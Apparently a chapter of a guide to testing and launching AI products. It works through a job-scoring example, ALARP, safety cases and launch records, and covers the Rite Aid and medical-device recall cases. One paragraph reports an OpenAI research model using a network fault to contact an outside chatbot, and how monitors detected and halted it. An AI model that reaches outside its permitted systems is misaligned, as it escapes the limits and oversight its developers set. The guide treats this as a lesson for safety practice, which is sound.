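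A hiring product is unlikely to break into anything, but an agent version could email rejections to real applicants or overwrite an employer's records during a test. Before each run, the developer should check that the test system is isolated, for example by trying to send a message from it to an outside address the developer controls. If the message arrives, the test should not start. The invented applicants should have email addresses that the developer owns, in case the isolation fails later. The agent's instructions should also state which systems it may use, and someone who can stop the run should watch it.

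## Deciding whether to launch and recording what was known

The job-scoring developer now has test results to compare with the pass marks it set in advance. It has to deal with each failure, judge the risk that remains and decide whether to launch.

### Redesign first, warnings last

As under Article 9, the developer tries redesign first, then protective measures, then warnings. CEN's draft risk management standard calls this order the "hierarchy of risk control".

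The steps are ordered by how much they depend on people. Better extraction software works on every CV, whoever the recruiter is. An alert about missing text works only if someone responds, and a line in the manual works only if the recruiter has read it and has time to act on it. In the experiment with Italian and German professionals described earlier, people who were warned that their AI could discriminate followed its advice as often as people who were told theirs was fair.

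For example, the plan allows one failure in 4,740 uploads for lost text (H1). The first test finds 12 failures, all in scanned CVs. The developer replaces the extraction software with a model that transcribes images of the pages, and 4,740 new uploads produce four failures, all in faint scans. The product has failed again, because although the observed rate of 0.84 per 1,000 is under the limit of 1 in 1,000, the true rate could still be as high as 1.9 per 1,000 at the agreed 95% confidence.

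The next step is a protective measure, such as sending every scan to a recruiter without a score. If 10% of applications are scans, recruiters have to read 100,000 more applications a year, which takes over 3,300 hours at two minutes each. A warning that "scanned CVs may be incomplete" would cost almost nothing, so developers are tempted to start with it.

Both fixes create new hazards. The transcribing model may guess at words it can't read and turn "2 years" into "12 years". The test for H1 wouldn't catch this because it counts only missing text. Recruiters may also leave the unscored pile until they have filled their interview slots. The developer adds both hazards to the table and reruns every test that the fixes could affect. This includes the tests of the whole product but not the component tests, whose results are still valid because they used text that people had already checked.

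Protective measures also need testing, including for speed. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI used a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

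### Judging the risk that remains

After these steps, the developer compares each residual risk with the limit it set for that hazard. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets the Act through a safety engineering principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, a developer keeps reducing a serious risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the risk is still unacceptable after the best available measures, the developer shouldn't release the product.

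For example, people could check the extracted text of all one million applications. That would take about 33,000 hours and, if the product had met its pass mark, would catch at most 1,000 incomplete CVs, or one for every 33 hours of work. Most people would call that disproportionate. But ALARP is Teichmann's reading of the Act, whose rule on design changes refers to what is technically feasible without mentioning cost. A developer that rejects a feasible redesign as too expensive is therefore taking a legal risk.

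Discrimination is harder to judge. Teichmann notes that the Act gives no numerical limit for bias, so the developer has to choose one and defend it.

The developer then judges all the remaining risks together, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one, especially if they fall on the same group. Suppose the model undervalues unfamiliar degrees, misreads foreign date formats and marks down unusual job titles. Each fault affects 8 in 10,000 applications, within a limit of 1 in 1,000. But if all three affect only the 5% of applicants who trained abroad, each affects 1.6% of that group, and together they affect nearly 5% of it, or about one in 21.

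Several risks can also depend on the same safeguard. If the developer accepted the risks of lost text, biased scores and hidden instructions because recruiters read a random sample of low-scoring applications, all three rise when busy recruiters stop reading the sample. Listing the risks that depend on each safeguard makes this shared dependence easy to see.

### The launch meeting for the job-scoring product

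Suppose every other hazard has passed, and three problems remain:

| Hazard | Pass mark | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: lost text | At most one failure in 4,740 uploads | Four failures after the redesign | Failed |
| H2: unequal scores, applicants over 55 | Gap in false negative rates below 5 percentage points, including the margin of error | 4 points, give or take 5.9 | Inconclusive |
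| H3: growing prejudice, through updates to the prompt | Impact ratio does not fall over five simulated rounds | Nobody has run the simulation | Untested |

In the age comparison, the product missed 30% of 1,400 qualified younger applicants and 34% of 300 qualified older ones. The true gap could be anything from 1.9 points in favour of older applicants to 9.9 points against them. If 15% of the million applications come from people over 55, and 30% of those people are qualified, a 9.9-point gap would deprive about 4,500 qualified older people a year of the chance of an interview.

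The developer can delay the launch, narrow the product's intended purpose, release it in stages or cancel it.

Delaying the launch makes sense when the developer can gather more evidence without putting anyone at risk, as it can here through silent running. The developer needs about 24,000 more applications to bring the number of qualified older applicants up to 1,400. Employers that account for a quarter of the expected volume would receive that many in five weeks. The delay costs five weeks of sales. It would also hurt applicants if the product were fairer than the recruiters it replaces, but nobody has shown that it is.

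More data may still not settle the question. With 1,400 people in each group, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the product passes only if the measured gap is below 1.5 points. If the real gap is 4 points, showing that it is below 5 would take about 16,700 qualified applicants in each group. The developer should therefore also use the five weeks to look for the cause of the gap.

**Narrowing the purpose** is suitable when the product fails only on inputs it can recognise. The developer can stop scoring scans, but the software has to enforce this. If the manual excludes scans but the upload page accepts them, employers will upload them. Narrowing can't solve the age problem, because no employer can lawfully promise to receive only young applicants.

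**Releasing in stages** suits hazards that appear only in real use, such as recruiters gradually ceasing to read CVs. It would be a poor way to assess the age gap, because six weeks at 1% of volume would bring in only about 50 qualified older applicants. That is too few to measure the gap reliably, and those applicants would still face the risk.

**Cancelling** is right if the gap is real, it comes from the supplier's model, and no other model does better. Money already spent is not a reason to continue.

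The untested hazard is simpler to address, because the developer can launch without the planned feature that would update the prompt every month from recruiters' latest choices. The product then can't learn from its own decisions, so the simulation can wait until someone wants to turn the feature on.

The developer therefore decides not to launch yet. It switches off the monthly updates, sends scans to recruiters, tests that arrangement on new uploads and runs the product silently for five weeks. It will then meet again and, if everything passes, release the product to 1% of vacancies.

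### Who makes the decision

The product team knows the product best, but it has promised customers a date and may see an inconclusive result as good enough. A reviewer from elsewhere in the company has less at stake but still depends on the same employer. An outside assessor depends less on the company, although the company usually pays the assessor and decides what the assessor sees. A regulator is the most independent, but may be slow or ask a narrower question than whether the product works.

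OpenAI uses internal reviewers and has begun to add outside ones. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before staff can use a model outside the isolated research systems, OpenAI tests whether it gets around security restrictions and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from staff use, and outsiders test the most capable models.

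OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. It acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows releases, but says this gives it more confidence to proceed. The delays are evidence that the reviews can stop a launch, but they don't show how often the reviews pass a model that they should have stopped.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, management can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group assesses residual risk and advises whether a model is safe enough to deploy. One argument for this arrangement is that management should make the decision because it answers for the whole company. But management also answers for missed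 revenue, which is an argument against letting it overrule the group.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules for this work cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They matter because an assessor who can't publish an unwelcome finding has little influence over a launch.

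Regulatory approval can also be weaker evidence of a product's benefit than it seems. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, clears nearly all AI devices through a route called 510(k). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that this route requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one, whose own evidence may be limited. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* that the FDA does not necessarily require proof that a device improves patients' health.

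The job-scoring company is too small for a board committee, but it can give a manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch the power to stop it. It can also pay an outside assessor to check the age comparison, the result most open to wishful interpretation. Judging by the tests in Singapore's pilot, such a check should fit within the five-week delay.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It differs from a folder of test results because it explains why the results support the conclusion. For the lost text, a small part of one might read:

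- **Claim:** fewer than 1 in 1,000 scored applications have text missing.
- **Evidence:** at most one failure in 4,740 randomly chosen uploads.
- **Assumptions:** the product recognises scans, and new employers' files resemble those in the test.
- **What would defeat the claim:** an employer whose recruitment website converts every CV into an image.

A reviewer who doubts the claim can go straight to the assumption that seems weakest. But because the writer sets out to show that the product is safe, they will tend to find reasons to conclude that it is. The company can reduce this risk by asking someone else to write the best case against launching.

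OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. Ideally these would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that they can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour as they become more capable. A useful safety case is a more realistic goal for a job-scoring product, because its task is much narrower.

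### What the record should contain

The record should allow someone who wasn't at the meeting to reconstruct what the developer knew on the day it decided. It needs:

- every hazard the team considered, including those it rejected and why
- each pass mark, with the date the team set it and any later change
- the exact versions of the model, prompt and software in each test
- full results, including failed runs, abandoned tests and cases that someone excluded
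- objections, in the objector's own words
- the reasons for accepting each remaining risk and the overall risk, with the name of the person who accepted them
- the evidence that would reopen the decision

Teams often leave rejected hazards out of the record, but the reason for rejecting a hazard may stop being true. If a team dismissed hidden text in Polish because the product accepted only English CVs, later teams can see from the record that they should test for it when the product starts accepting Polish ones. Objections are also easy to lose, particularly vague ones like the unease of OpenAI's testers before the GPT-4o update. Writing down "the summaries of older applicants seem cooler, but I can't say why" gives someone a reason to measure the difference.

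The conditions for reopening the decision should be specific. For the age gap, the entry could read: "Meet again within a week if the measured gap reaches 3 points in any month with at least 500 qualified older applicants, if the supplier changes the model, or if an employer reports a complaint about age."

The team should keep the record in a system that dates every entry and preserves earlier versions, since a pass mark that someone could have edited after the test proves little. EU rules require developers to delete the sensitive data they use to correct bias, so the record should keep group totals and how they were calculated instead of individual applicants' ethnicity or health. A full record can also be used against the company in court, but mainly if the company launched the product despite a known fault.

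### Rite Aid's untested facial recognition

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. From 2012 to 2020, cameras in some stores compared customers' faces with a list of suspected shoplifters and sent alerts to employees' phones. Most entries on the list included an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

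The FTC says Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before using it and didn't ask its first vendor for test results. Under the contract, the vendor made no promises about accuracy. Rite Aid began with a pilot in a few stores but didn't measure how often the alerts were wrong. An internal presentation in favour of expansion then listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". When Rite Aid changed vendors, it again sought no evidence of accuracy.

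The alerts contained strong signs of errors. One person's entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores in five days. Another entry, from a store in the Bronx, set off over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. A simple search for people who seemed to be in two distant cities on the same day would have found many of the errors. But employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, so Rite Aid couldn't calculate an error rate.

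Rite Aid employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false facial recognition match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, compared with about 40% of the stores with facial recognition. The FTC says Rite Aid never checked whether accuracy varied by race or sex.

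No court tested these allegations, and Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying them. The company told Legal Dive that it had piloted the technology in a limited number of stores and had stopped using it more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation. The FTC said in its announcement that the technology was used in hundreds of stores.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. Before using any other biometric surveillance system on customers, and every year afterwards, it must:

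- assess the risks in writing, including what employees may foreseeably do after a wrong result
- test the system in conditions that closely match real use
- measure the error rate and any significant differences by race, sex, age or disability
- give the written assessment to its board

Rite Aid may not use such a system without reliable scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate. It must also stop using the system if it has reason to believe that wrong results could seriously harm people and it can't promptly fix the problem. The order binds only Rite Aid, but other companies can use it as a checklist because it details what the FTC thought was missing.

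### Recalls of AI medical devices

Rite Aid is a single case. To look for a wider pattern, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records up to November 2024. They classified each device by whether public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, a test on past patients' data, or a trial that followed new patients.

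Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some of them several times. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, and 109 resulted from wrong diagnoses or measurements. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

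This doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls. Careful companies may both validate their devices and build better ones, in which case making a careless company run a study might change little. Some devices may also have had studies that never appeared in the public summaries. A recall requires someone to notice the fault and act on it, so a device with no recalls may have had less scrutiny.

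Another result from the study shows why such comparisons need care. The odds of recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from companies listed on a stock exchange, which made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. A listing can't itself make a device fail, but Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too soon. Listed companies might also sell more complicated devices or be better at finding faults.

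A later study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate was three times as high for devices without a study, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Hardware mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products.

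Ren and colleagues also found that the problems reported most often for recalled devices concerned how people used them. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, compared with 31 of the other 872. A study that measures only the algorithm's accuracy could easily miss such problems, because nobody has to operate the device during the test.
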